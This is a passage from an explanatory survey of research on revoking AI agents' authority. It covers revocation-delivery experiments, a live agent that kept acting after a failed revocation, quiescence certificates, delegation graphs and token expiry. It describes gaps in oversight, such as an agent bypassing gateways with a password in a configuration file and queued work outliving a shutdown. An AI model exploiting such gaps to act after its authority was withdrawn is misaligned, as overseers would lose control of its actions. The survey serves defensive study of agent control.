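A receiver can acknowledge a notice before it has told any gateway about it. The standard for sending these notices, *Push-Based Security Event Token (SET) Delivery Using HTTP* by Backman, Jones and colleagues, recommends that the receiver validate the notice, store it and immediately reply with the code 202. The receiver should do any further processing separately so that the sender doesn't have to wait. A receiver that follows this advice has reached C3 when it replies, but it may not have started on C4.

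The receiver may ignore the notice, because the standard does not treat these notices as commands. Once the receiver acknowledges the notice, it is not guaranteed a second copy. If it then fails to reach its gateways, nothing prompts the sender to resend the notice.

Network designers faced this problem decades ago. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes how the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, returned an acknowledgement for every message it delivered. The acknowledgement was of little use to applications because it didn't show whether the receiving computer had acted on the message. Only the application at the other end could confirm that.

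The same paper describes an MIT network that checked data as it travelled between gateways, but not while a gateway held it in memory. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, which gradually corrupted some of an operating system's source files. Programmers had assumed that the checks made the whole route reliable. In Liu and colleagues' system, the notice can likewise get lost between two stages that both appear to work.

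The revocation standards allow for the delay. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that some servers may know about a revoked token before others do, and they forbid the client to use the token once it has received the success code. An auditor can't rely on this rule, because it works only if the agent she is checking obeys it. In Parecki's draft, the success code means only that the issuer has begun to revoke the user's tokens. The issuer may send a second notice when it has finished, but this notice is optional and covers the issuer's own tokens and its demand for a new login. The notice doesn't require a receipt from any gateway.

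### Cutting one receiver off from its gateways

Liu and colleagues rented 16 machines in one AWS region. Eight ran the gateways. The other eight ran Keycloak (an open-source identity server) and its database, the two receivers (A and B), a file service, a database service, a program that sent the agent's calls, and another that controlled the fault.

The team used the same 225 calls throughout. If a gateway allowed them, 112 would each create a file and 113 would each add a database row. The team took the list from recordings of AI agents working on benchmark tasks. It had not kept the calls' original contents, so it used simple, reversible changes instead.

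The 225 calls went to the eight gateways in turn, so one gateway handled 29 calls and the others handled 28 each. Receiver A's four gateways handled 113 in total, and receiver B's handled 112.

A block of the experiment had three phases. In each phase, the software opened a real login session at Keycloak, ended it, waited for the gateways to reach the expected state, and then sent all 225 calls.

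1. In normal delivery, both receivers passed the notice on to their gateways.
2. In the fault phase, a firewall rule on receiver B's machine blocked its messages to the gateways. Keycloak could still reach receiver B, and the agent's calls could still reach every gateway.
3. In recovery, the team removed the rule and waited for receiver B's gateways to return receipts. It then repeated the calls in a fresh set of files and rows, so that leftovers from the fault phase would not count.

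Half of the blocks began with normal delivery and half with the fault, followed by its recovery. The team ran 30 blocks, set up the whole system again on another 16 machines, and ran 30 more. Both sets gave the same totals:

| Phase | Receiver B's record | Receipts from B's gateways, per block | Calls allowed, out of 6,750 | Effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal delivery | Acknowledged and stored | 4 | 0 | 0 |
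| Fault | Acknowledged and stored | 0 | 3,360 | 3,360 |
| Recovery | Acknowledged and stored | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In every block, 112 of the 225 calls (49.78%) took effect during the fault, and these were exactly the calls that went to receiver B's gateways. The order of the phases helps rule out two other explanations. Calls took effect during the fault, so the gateways had not been refusing all calls from the start. They refused the calls during recovery, so the fault had not permanently damaged them.

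The 49.78% follows from the experiment's design, so it is not an estimate of how often revocations fail in practice. If receiver B had served only one gateway with 28 calls, the share would have been 12.4%. Running 60 blocks doesn't make the figure more informative, because the design produces the same number each time. Repeating the experiment on a second set of machines shows only that the result didn't depend on something peculiar to the first set.

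A gateway can also be expected to keep accepting calls when nobody has told it to stop. The more useful finding is that the delivery records looked the same in the normal and fault phases, so an administrator who saw only those records would have closed the ticket both times. An access probe could have missed the fault too, because a tester whose calls all went through receiver A's gateways would have seen only refusals.

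The team also tried a delivery method in which the receiver collects notices from Keycloak instead of waiting for them. This worked, but it could not have repaired the earlier kind of failure, because Keycloak stops holding a notice for collection once a receiver has acknowledged it. To recover automatically, a system would need to detect missing receipts from the gateways, keep each notice pending until the receipts arrive, or give the gateways another source to check.

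### Two runs with identical records

Liu and colleagues also prove, by comparing two possible runs, that no one can determine from the delivery records alone whether a revocation is complete.

In the first run, the issuer records the revocation and sends the notice to both receivers, which acknowledge it, store it and pass it on. Every gateway then starts refusing the agent, and no call takes effect.

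The second run is identical to the first until both receivers have stored the notice. Then one receiver fails to reach one gateway, which still has its old copy of the agent's permissions. The agent makes a call through that gateway and creates a file.

Suppose someone must decide whether the revocation is complete, using only evidence from C0 to C3. This evidence is the same in both runs, so any fixed method must give the same answer for both. Answering "complete" would be wrong for the second run, while answering "not complete" would mean failing to recognise that the first run succeeded. Better signatures or more acknowledgements would not change this, because they would also be the same in both runs.

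The two solutions are to collect evidence from the gateways and the systems where effects would occur, or to build the system so that the second run can't happen. For example, a gateway could refuse every call unless it has just confirmed with a central service that the permission still stands. A gateway that loses its connection to that service would then stop accepting calls.

Under this second option, the gateway also refuses legitimate calls when the connection fails. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, in which some gateways could not receive updates, checking every call this way reduced legitimate availability by a fifth. It also needed 600 messages per gateway, compared with about eight for a design that sent notices and repaired failed deliveries. The shop might accept these drawbacks for an agent that can issue refunds, but not for one that answers questions about delivery times.

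The same argument applies at the end of the observation period. Two runs could match until the end of *W*, and then an effect could occur a minute later in only one of them. Evidence collected by the end of *W* could not distinguish the two runs, so the completion condition has to specify a period.

### A live agent

The 225 calls were the same whether or not the gateways accepted them. A real agent reacts to whether its calls are accepted, so Liu and colleagues also tested an unmodified agent from MCPMark, a benchmark in which AI models carry out tasks through MCP tools. The agent used gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. It did ten file and database tasks, each twice with no revocation, twice with a normal revocation and twice with a failed one, for a total of 60 runs.

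In the runs with a revocation, the software waited for the agent's first tool call to finish. Before returning the result, it ended the agent's session at Keycloak and checked that both receivers had the notice. The agent then got the result and could continue, change its plan or stop.

| | Normal revocation | Failed revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs in which the agent made later calls | 17 | 18 |
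| Later calls | 31 | 344 |
| Later calls allowed | 0 | 344 |
| Runs with at least one effect | 0 | 16 |
| Effects | 0 | 145 |

An agent whose calls keep being refused soon runs out of things to try, while one whose calls work carries on with its task. Among runs with later calls, the average was about two such calls when revocation worked and 19 when it failed. The totals of 31 and 344 calls therefore don't measure how much worse the failed revocation was.

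The three normal runs with no later calls provide no evidence about enforcement, so Liu and colleagues classify them as "no exposure" and do not count them as completed revocations. The same caution applied to Anthropic's evaluations, where a run could not reveal an open internet connection if the model never tried to use it.

The agent also completed only 4 of the 60 runs by the benchmark's criteria. The runs are still useful evidence, because an agent can damage a database while failing at its task. But a more capable agent could make very different calls after a refusal, including attempts to get around the gateways. The experiment tested one model on ten tasks, which is too few to show how often that would happen.

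### Why calls and effects need separate records

In the main experiment, the team checked the file service's list of files and the rows in the database to determine which calls had taken effect, rather than relying on the gateways' replies. For the live agent, it compared the state of the files before and after, and used the database's own log of writes.

This protects against a gateway that reports a refusal even though the call went through. It can also catch a call that passed the gateway just before the revocation and took effect just after. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that revoking a credential does not cancel a request that a service has already received.

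An auditor who inspected only the files and the database would also have missed some violations. In 2 of the 18 failed revocations where the agent made later calls, the gateways allowed the calls but no file or row changed. Liu and colleagues' program reported a violation in both because it also records whether the gateways allowed each call.

This case matters more for the shop because its support agent mainly reads customer records and changes nothing. So the auditor needs the gateways' decisions and the database's read log, as well as a record of changes. If she can choose the test calls, she can include some that would add a harmless row, which gives her evidence from the database that doesn't depend on the gateway.

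### Stopping too early

Liu and colleagues tested how much it matters which stage an administrator treats as the end of revocation. They compared three rules on eight test cases, only one of which met their condition for completion.

| Rule for declaring completion | Correct completions | False completions |
|---|---|---|
| The receivers have stored the notice (C3) | 1 | 7 |
| Every gateway has returned a receipt (C4) | 1 | 5 |
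| The full condition, including effects | 1 | 0 |

Under the first rule, the administrator would have declared all eight cases complete, seven of them wrongly. Waiting for receipts from every gateway would have avoided only two of those seven mistakes.

Of the five that remained, three had evidence of a violation. In another, the observation period had not ended, and in the last, evidence about effects was missing. The revocation might have worked in those two, but the administrator could not yet know. "False completion" therefore means a conclusion that the evidence didn't support. This is the right standard for an auditor, but it covers more than cases in which an agent still had access.

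The comparison also doesn't measure how often each rule fails in practice. Liu and colleagues wrote the cases to test their own program and decided the right answers before running the comparison. A perfect score for their rule therefore shows that the program follows their definition, but not that the definition is the best one.

At the shop's scale of eight gateways and 225 calls, the program usually reached a verdict in just over a millisecond. In larger tests, saving the evidence took almost four seconds for receipts from 1,024 gateways and about ten seconds for the results of 10,000 calls.

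### Two predictions that failed

Before running their tests, Liu and colleagues set targets for two further ideas, and both missed.

The first was a way to repair failed deliveries. Besides sending notices directly, it had gateways pass them to each other and check a shared log. The team compared it with other methods in a simulation of 1,000 gateways, with a limit of 8.1 messages per gateway. When 20% of direct notices failed, the repair method allowed an average of 0.88 calls per gateway after the revocation and needed 8.0 messages. A method in which gateways only check a log at intervals allowed 50.5 calls. When half of the direct notices failed, the repair method still allowed only 1.7 calls, but it exceeded the limit with 9.5 messages, while the log method needed 6.0.

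The authors chose this limit themselves. An extra message or two at each of the shop's eight gateways would make little difference, and the shop might well prefer the method that failed to meet the limit. For a company with far more gateways and frequent revocations, the extra traffic could matter.

The second idea was to set priorities by risk instead of treating everything equally. Liu and colleagues predicted that this would reduce two measures of harm by at least 30%. They tested it on 204 recorded attempts at benchmark tasks and found slightly more harm on both measures. The difference on the main measure was 0.09 (95% interval −0.28 to 0.53), so the data are compatible with a benefit, no difference or a larger harm. They do not claim that the idea works, and they did not adjust their targets afterwards.

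### How far the results apply

The results come from one paper, written for a conference in Hong Kong at the end of November 2026. The same team ran both sets of blocks, so the second set is not an independent replication. The team also wrote the receivers, the gateways and the software that matches a Keycloak session to an agent's permission.

Keycloak added support for sending these security notices in version 26.7, as an experimental feature. In its documentation, *Shared Signals Framework (SSF)*, Keycloak (2026) tells users not to run the feature in production. Liu and colleagues do not blame Keycloak for the failure, because it correctly recorded that receiver B had accepted the notice.

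To check that their own gateway software wasn't the cause, they repeated the test on one machine with Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used program for making access decisions. One copy of OPA handled the file calls and a second handled the database calls. When the team blocked updates to the first copy, all 112 file calls took effect and all 113 database calls failed. This supports the claim that the problem can occur with different software, but the team still introduced the fault deliberately. None of their experiments shows how often a receiver loses contact with its gateways in a working company.

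The monitoring program also accepts the records for C0 to C2 as supplied and relies on the stored receipts and effects being unaltered. Someone who controlled those stores could make a failed revocation look complete.

Even with honest records, a verdict of "complete" covers only the gateways on the list. If the shop set up a ninth gateway for a trial and forgot it, the program would not wait for its receipt or send it test calls. Cloudflare's overlooked credentials show how easily this can happen. The auditor can compare the list with the gateways in the database's connection log, though a gateway that nobody has used recently may not appear there.

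The support agent can also bypass the gateways by using the database password in the configuration file. C5 counts only effects that came through a listed gateway, so a row that the agent added with the password would not prevent a verdict of "complete". If the shop logs database writes, the log would still contain the change. The auditor should match every write during the observation period to a gateway's record of an allowed call or to another known program, and investigate any that she cannot match.

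## A proposed certificate that an agent's authority has ended

A write that the auditor can't match may come from work that the support agent started before the revocation. Agents can leave messages in queues, set timers, pass credentials to other programs and reserve payments, and any of these can cause an effect after the agent has stopped. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, published in September 2026, Zhu and Wang propose a certificate that covers this leftover work. It would show that a withdrawn authority can no longer cause a new effect at any service on an agreed list.

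### A refund that arrives after the shutdown

Suppose the shop also lets the support agent give refunds, with the customer service manager's approval. On Friday afternoon the agent reserves a €120 refund at the payment provider. It then puts a message in a queue for a worker, a program that completes jobs from the queue. At 17:00 the administrator cancels the agent's task, receives a confirmation, revokes the agent's token and checks that its process has ended. At 17:20 the worker reaches the message and pays out the refund.

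This example applies Zhu and Wang's opening counterexample to the shop. The administrator's observations were all accurate, but none were about the queue.

| Observation | What it confirms | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| The service confirmed the cancellation | It accepted or attempted the request | Work that it had already passed on |
| The issuer revoked the token | That token should no longer work | Jobs the token started, and other credentials obtained with it |
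| The process ended | One program stopped on one machine | Messages, timers and reservations elsewhere |

The confirmation guarantees little by design. MCP's rules for long tasks allow a cancellation to take effect gradually, and Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for communication between agents, guarantees only an attempt to cancel. Neither could safely guarantee more, because remote work may already be impossible to stop.

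Zhu and Wang use "root" to mean an original approval from which other authority derives, such as the manager's approval of refunds. Each certificate would cover one root. It would not mean that every program had stopped, that the task was complete or that anyone had reversed earlier effects. It also would not cover information the agent had already read, so a support agent that had copied customer records into its notes would still have them.

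### How the protocol works

The shutdown begins at 17:00:00, when the issuer permanently records that the manager's approval has ended. From then on, the issuer refuses to issue, pass on or widen any authority under that approval. In the same step, it finalizes a list of every service and message channel that work under the approval can reach, and a list of the messages that programs have already sent under it. The late refund is still possible at this stage because the worker needs nothing new from the issuer.

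Each provider on the list then sets up a barrier at the last point where it decides whether an effect may go ahead. Suppose the payment provider does this at 17:00:08. It records the barrier in the same log as its payment decisions, so every decision falls before or after it. If the provider accepted a refund at 17:00:05, the refund stands, but the provider must issue a receipt that identifies it. The provider refuses a refund that arrives at 17:00:09 under the old approval. The protocol relies only on the order of entries within each provider's log, so the issuer's and the provider's clocks don't have to agree.

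Next, each provider lists everything that still carries the old authority, including tasks, credentials, sessions, queued messages, timers, webhooks, reservations and planned retries. For each item, the provider must show that the item has ended, that it can no longer cause an effect, that the provider accepted its effect before the barrier, or that it now depends on a different approval. A cancellation request alone isn't enough proof.

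Messages in transit between providers need separate accounting. Suppose the queue sends the refund message and then reports that it is empty, while the worker's machine reports that it has no jobs just before the message arrives. Both reports are correct, even though the refund message is still in transit.

Zhu and Wang therefore give each message a unique identifier. Let *T* be the messages on the issuer's fixed list, *S* the messages that senders report having sent, and *R* the messages for which a recipient has reported a final outcome. The outcome can be that the recipient accepted the message, refused it at the barrier or let it expire under an enforced deadline. The accounts balance only if

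*T* = *S* = *R*,

with each identifier appearing exactly once in each list. Comparing totals would be unsafe. If *T* contains messages 1, 2 and 3, and the recipients report outcomes for 1, 2 and 2 again, both totals are three but nobody has accounted for message 3. If a recipient accepted a message, the resulting job must also appear on that recipient's own list.

Finally, each provider signs a report, and a verifier combines the reports. They must all refer to the same shutdown, list of services and settings. They can arrive in any order, and duplicates have no effect. If a provider signs two different reports for the same shutdown, the later one does not replace the earlier one, and the conflict prevents a certificate from being issued.

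### Three verdicts

The verifier returns one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | Evidence | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | Every report is complete, and nothing on the lists can cause a new effect under the withdrawn approval | Rely on the certificate, within its limits |
| Not quiescent | The reports reveal something that can still cause an effect, or an effect that a provider accepted after its barrier | Close the remaining work or move it to another approval, and investigate any late effect |
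| Indeterminate | The reports reveal no leftover work, but one is missing, outdated or in conflict with another | Obtain the evidence or isolate the service |

The verifier looks for known leftovers first. If it finds an open reservation, it returns the verdict "not quiescent" even if another provider has not reported, because the missing report could not change that verdict.

Suppose the payment provider has sent no report by 18:00. Its reporting software may have crashed after every reservation had ended, or while a refund was still pending. The verifier can't tell which happened, so treating silence as success would sometimes certify a failed shutdown. Zhu and Wang therefore don't let a verdict change from "indeterminate" to "quiescent" because of a timeout, repeated attempts, a majority of favourable reports or the agent's own assurance. The six-stage contract by Liu and colleagues also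 has a separate verdict for missing evidence.

The drawback is that a provider that never comes back online can prevent a certificate forever, even if no work remained there. Zhu and Wang's proof that the verifier will eventually issue a certificate relies on further assumptions, including that every provider recovers and every message reaches a final outcome.

### One worker, two managers

The worker in the shop may have more than one source of authority. Suppose the customer service manager has approved it to process refunds (*A*), and the finance manager has separately given it the same approval (*B*). The administrator now withdraws *A*.

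Zhu and Wang record the minimal sufficient sets of approvals for each job. A set is sufficient if its approvals together permit the job, and minimal if removing any one of them would end that permission. If *A* alone is enough, {*A*, *B*} is not minimal. When someone withdraws *A*, the recorded sets that contain it no longer permit the job.

| The shop's rule | Sets before | Sets after *A* ends | What happens to the job |
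|---|---|---|---|
| Either manager can approve it | {*A*}, {*B*} | {*B*} | It may continue under *B* |
| Both managers must approve it | {*A*, *B*} | None | It must stop |
| The service manager can approve it alone, or the finance manager and the owner (*C*) together | {*A*}, {*B*, *C*} | {*B*, *C*} | It may continue if *B* and *C* are both current |

Deleting the worker would be wrong if either manager's approval is enough, because it would also stop refunds that the finance manager still wants. Leaving the worker unchanged would also be wrong, because it took on the €120 refund under *A*, and that refund would go out on an approval that no longer exists. *B* doesn't fix this by itself, because nobody has decided whether this refund may proceed under *B*.

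Zhu and Wang instead require an explicit switch. The system checks the job again under *B* and replaces *A* with *B* in a single step, so the job never runs under both approvals or neither. The remaining operation must stay the same, and the system issues a receipt that works only once. If the finance manager's approval covers refunds of up to €100, {*B*} was never sufficient for this job and the worker must drop the job. Any task the worker has already passed to another program needs its own switch, unless the same step covers it.

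A record of current permissions may not be enough to work out these sets. *ResidualAuth* shows that two histories can lead to identical permissions but require opposite decisions after the same revocation. Suppose the customer service manager approved the support agent, which then delegated refunds to the worker. In a second history, the manager also approved the worker directly. A table of whose authority reaches whom would be the same for both histories, because the manager's authority reaches the agent and the worker, and the agent's authority reaches the worker. But if the agent withdraws its delegation, the worker should lose its authority in the first history and keep it in the second.

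The same study found that language models sometimes gave wrong answers even when their memory held a valid record of the permissions. The shop should therefore use ordinary software to store the history and calculate the result.

### Withdrawing one delegation

The administrator may also want to withdraw a single delegation without closing anyone's account. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, published in August, define which agents should then lose their authority. They draw each agent as a point and each delegation as an arrow. If *reach*(*G*) is the set of agents that a chain of arrows connects to an original approval in graph *G*, then withdrawing delegation *e* should affect exactly these agents:

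*lost*(*e*) = *reach*(*G*) − *reach*(*G* without *e*)

Suppose a scheduling agent and a billing agent both delegate to the worker, which delegates to an email agent. If the scheduling agent withdraws its delegation, the worker and the email agent should keep their authority, because they still have it through the billing agent. A simpler rule that revokes the worker and everything below it would wrongly stop both agents.

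The opposite mistake can occur when work crosses between companies. If the worker has delegated to a courier company's agent and the shop's only delegation to the worker then ends, both should lose their authority. But if the revocation covers only the shop's own systems, the courier's agent keeps working.

Simultaneous withdrawals are another source of mistakes. An administrator responding to an incident may well withdraw several delegations at once. If only one of the scheduling and billing agents withdraws its delegation, the worker keeps its authority through the other. If both withdraw, the worker and the email agent lose their authority, but software that calculates the effect of each withdrawal separately and combines the results will conclude that nobody does. On randomly generated graphs, with two to four withdrawals at a time, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21%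 of cases.

Liu, Yu and Jiang also ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. In 320 selected withdrawals, the affected agent had another source of authority. VERA's rule kept the agent active every time, and the simpler rule revoked it every time. These results follow from the rules and the chosen workflows, so they don't show how often companies make the mistake. The team then examined 28 applications by other developers and found a step with several predecessors in 31 of 47 workflow graphs. Shared agents may therefore be common, but these graphs show how a program moves between steps, which may not match who gave authority to whom.

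VERA assumes that an agent needs only one surviving chain of delegation to keep its authority. If the shop requires both managers to approve a refund, VERA would let the worker continue after one of them withdrew, even though the set {*A*, *B*} shows that it must stop. VERA also relies on other software to deliver revocations and doesn't track queued work. The shop could use VERA to decide which agents should lose authority, then use Zhu and Wang's protocol to check what those agents left behind.

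### What the tests establish

Zhu and Wang built a working version of their protocol and tested it on 17 cases. The five most informative cases compare ways of stopping an effect that a worker has already scheduled. In each, the worker acknowledged a cancellation and then tried to carry out the effect anyway.

| What the controller did besides cancelling | Cases | The late effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | Accepted in both |
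| Retired the authority at its root | 1 | Accepted |
| Retired the authority and set up the barrier | 2 | Refused in both |

In every case, the worker scheduled the effect before the controller intervened, so the difference came from the barrier stopping the effect, not from the timing of the work. The software also refused late effects after a restart and when a second process tried to act on an outdated copy of the records. Other cases covered missing reports, messages in transit and the shared worker. All 17 outcomes matched those Zhu and Wang had specified.

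They also wrote a separate checker that shares no code with the main program. It agreed with all 17 results and rejected all 44 records that the team had altered. One alteration, for example, made a message appear to leave after the shutdown instead of before it. The team recalculated the records' digital fingerprints after each change, so the checker had to find contradictions in the events themselves rather than a fingerprint that no longer matched.

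These are good tests of whether the software follows its own rules. But the same team wrote the rules, the cases and the expected results, so a wrong assumption could have affected all three. The 44 alterations cover only the kinds of tampering the team thought of. Zhu and Wang also chose the cases deliberately, and the sampling formula used earlier for access audits requires a random sample, so the 17 clean results don't support the 16% upper bound on the failure rate that the formula would give.

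The tests also involved no outside provider, such as a payment company, cloud service or MCP server, so the results don't show whether one could set up a barrier or list its unfinished work. The worker was a real process, but its effects were entries in a local file.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, consider agents that rewrite or copy themselves. If an agent with a budget of 100 units creates two successors that each inherit its permissions, the successors can together spend 200 units. Restoring an old version of an agent could also restore authority that someone has since withdrawn. Their solution divides the budget between successors and treats a restored version as new. Their prototype made the expected decision in all 32 cases, and they also tried it with two publicly available self-modifying systems. But the prototype doesn't verify the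 identity of the programs that call it. A company would have to add that check before the paper's proof applied to its own system.

Tests on live systems show that a barrier can be hard to put in the right place. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Does Authorization End?*, studied Kafka, which stores streams of messages across several servers. He paused a write request after Kafka had authorised it, removed the sender's permission and waited until every server had applied the change. When he released the request, Kafka stored the message in all ten trials.

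In his first model, the revocation was finished once every server had applied it, so a proof from that model could have been correct about the servers' permissions without accounting for the late write. He then added a gate that blocks new requests and waits for earlier ones to finish before reporting success. In ten more trials, no message arrived after that report, and all the authorised work finished.

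He found a similar problem in NATS, another messaging system. Its counters showed no stored or pending messages, but a job it had already handed to another program could still publish a result. This happened in all 30 trials, and in none of 30 after he made the system wait for such jobs. Santos-Grueiro paused the work deliberately, so the trials show that this can happen but not how often it does. His Kafka repair covers only one kind of write, in one version, with a fixed set of servers. Zhu and Wang would accept this sort of evidence as one provider's report, so it could eventually help fill the gap in their tests.

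### Paths and approvals that the certificate leaves out

The protocol assumes that its list of services is complete. The verifier doesn't require a report from a provider that the shop left off the list, so it can return "quiescent" while a timer there is still running. Zhu and Wang exclude unlisted paths from their proof and rely on an audit of the list to find them. Santos-Grueiro likewise warns that his method can't detect a path missing from both the evidence and the model.

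Even a correct certificate can fail to show that the agent had no access. If the support agent uses the password in the configuration file to edit the database, that edit doesn't depend on the customer service manager's approval of refunds. The shop could hold a valid certificate that the approval had ended while the agent continued to edit the database. To conclude that the agent had no access, the auditor would need evidence about every approval and credential the agent could use, and a reason to believe there were no others.

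The providers also have to cooperate. Each one must recognise which requests depend on the withdrawn approval, check them all against the barrier, keep the barrier in place after a restart and report honestly. A signed report can still be false, because the signature only shows who wrote it. Even an honest provider may be unable to recognise which requests depend on the approval. For example, the help-desk product sends all its requests to the customer database under its own login, so the database can't distinguish the ones that began with the support agent.

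Applied to services from earlier in the audit, Zhu and Wang's conditions lead to different results:

| Service | What it can offer | Possible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's own gateways | A block, and a record of what they accepted before it | Could support a positive verdict if the shop builds these functions |
| An Entra access token without CAE | Expiry, normally within 90 minutes | The token has ended, but jobs it started need their own evidence |
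| A deleted Google API key | No confirmation that every server has applied the deletion, and no guaranteed maximum delay | Indeterminate |
| A help-desk product whose vendor reveals nothing about unfinished work | None of the required evidence | Indeterminate |

### Why an opaque service prevents a positive verdict

Zhu and Wang prove that nobody can reliably certify a shutdown if work can reach a service that offers no complete list of pending jobs, no way to block them, no guaranteed expiry and no receipt for their final outcome. Their proof, like the one by Liu and colleagues about delivery records, compares two situations that look the same to the verifier. In the shop's case, the service might have no work left from the support agent, or it might hold a delayed job that can still issue a refund.

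Let *q* be the probability that the verifier returns "quiescent", which must be the same in both situations. *q* must be 0 if the verifier is never to certify the delayed refund, but above 0 if it is ever to recognise that the empty service is safe. No method, even a randomised one, can satisfy both requirements, so the only safe verdict is "indeterminate".

This limit, unlike the undecidability of future permissions, comes from missing information, so the provider can remove it. It could list all its pending work, block the old approval, guarantee that jobs expire by a certain time, or issue a receipt once each job has reached its final outcome. The evidence has to be reliable, because a list that omits delayed jobs would leave the verifier with the same problem.

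If the provider won't help, the shop may be able to block the help-desk product's login at the customer database instead. That would stop any delayed job from reading or changing data there, but it would also stop the product's legitimate work, which uses the same login. It wouldn't stop a job that emails a customer using data the product has already copied.

### Expiry as an alternative to proof

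Short-lived credentials are a much simpler approach. The shop limits how long any leftover token can work, perhaps to the five minutes mentioned earlier, instead of proving that the support agent has no access left.

Liu, Yu and Jiang give a formula for the number of operations that may still get through. If an agent makes *v* calls a second, its token lasts *L* seconds and the revocation takes *d* seconds to arrive, the limit is

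*v* × (*L* + *d*).

At ten calls a second, with a five-minute token and a ten-second delay, up to 3,100 calls could still succeed. This may be acceptable if the agent looks up delivery times, but not if it issues refunds. Reducing the token's lifetime to 30 seconds lowers the maximum to 400 calls, but the agent then has to renew its token ten times as often.

South considers expiry by time a poor fit for fast agents and suggests also limiting the number of operations. A token that allows 20 refunds can't be used for a 21st, however fast the agent works. This works only if all the servers that accept the token share one count. Otherwise, each might allow 20. The limit must also cover any tokens the agent gives to others. If it gives five other agents 20 refunds each and keeps its own 20, the total rises to 120. Dividing the original allowance, as Zhu and Wang do for self-modifying agents,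 avoids this.

Delegation also makes revocation harder when services check tokens without contacting the issuer. South describes revoking a chain of delegated tokens as largely unsolved. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* describes one remedy, in which each token refers to the token it was derived from and the service checks the whole chain. Revoking one token then disables every token derived from it, but each further delegation adds a check. If each check takes 50 milliseconds, a chain of four adds 200 milliseconds to every call.

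Expiry has an advantage over the certificate because the shop doesn't have to find every copy of a token. A five-minute token stops working wherever someone has copied it, if services check the expiry time and the issuer refuses to renew it. A static password has no such time limit. Surapani and colleagues think the strongest approach combines a permanent identity record with short-lived, narrow permissions. The record lets the shop trace an agent's past actions after its permissions end.

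But a token's expiry doesn't stop work the agent has already started with it, such as the queued refund. Zhu and Wang therefore accept expiry as evidence only if the clock is trustworthy, the possible delay has a known limit, and the evidence also covers any work that resulted from the token.

For an agent that only reads order details, short-lived tokens and a check of its scheduled jobs are probably enough. For refunds, the shop has a stronger reason to ask the payment provider for a barrier and receipts, since a single late payment costs money. In both cases, the shop can rely less on old checks by making schedulers and workers request a fresh token under the original approval when a job starts. The export planned for 2 a.m. on Saturday would then fail because the issuer would refuse to issue a token.
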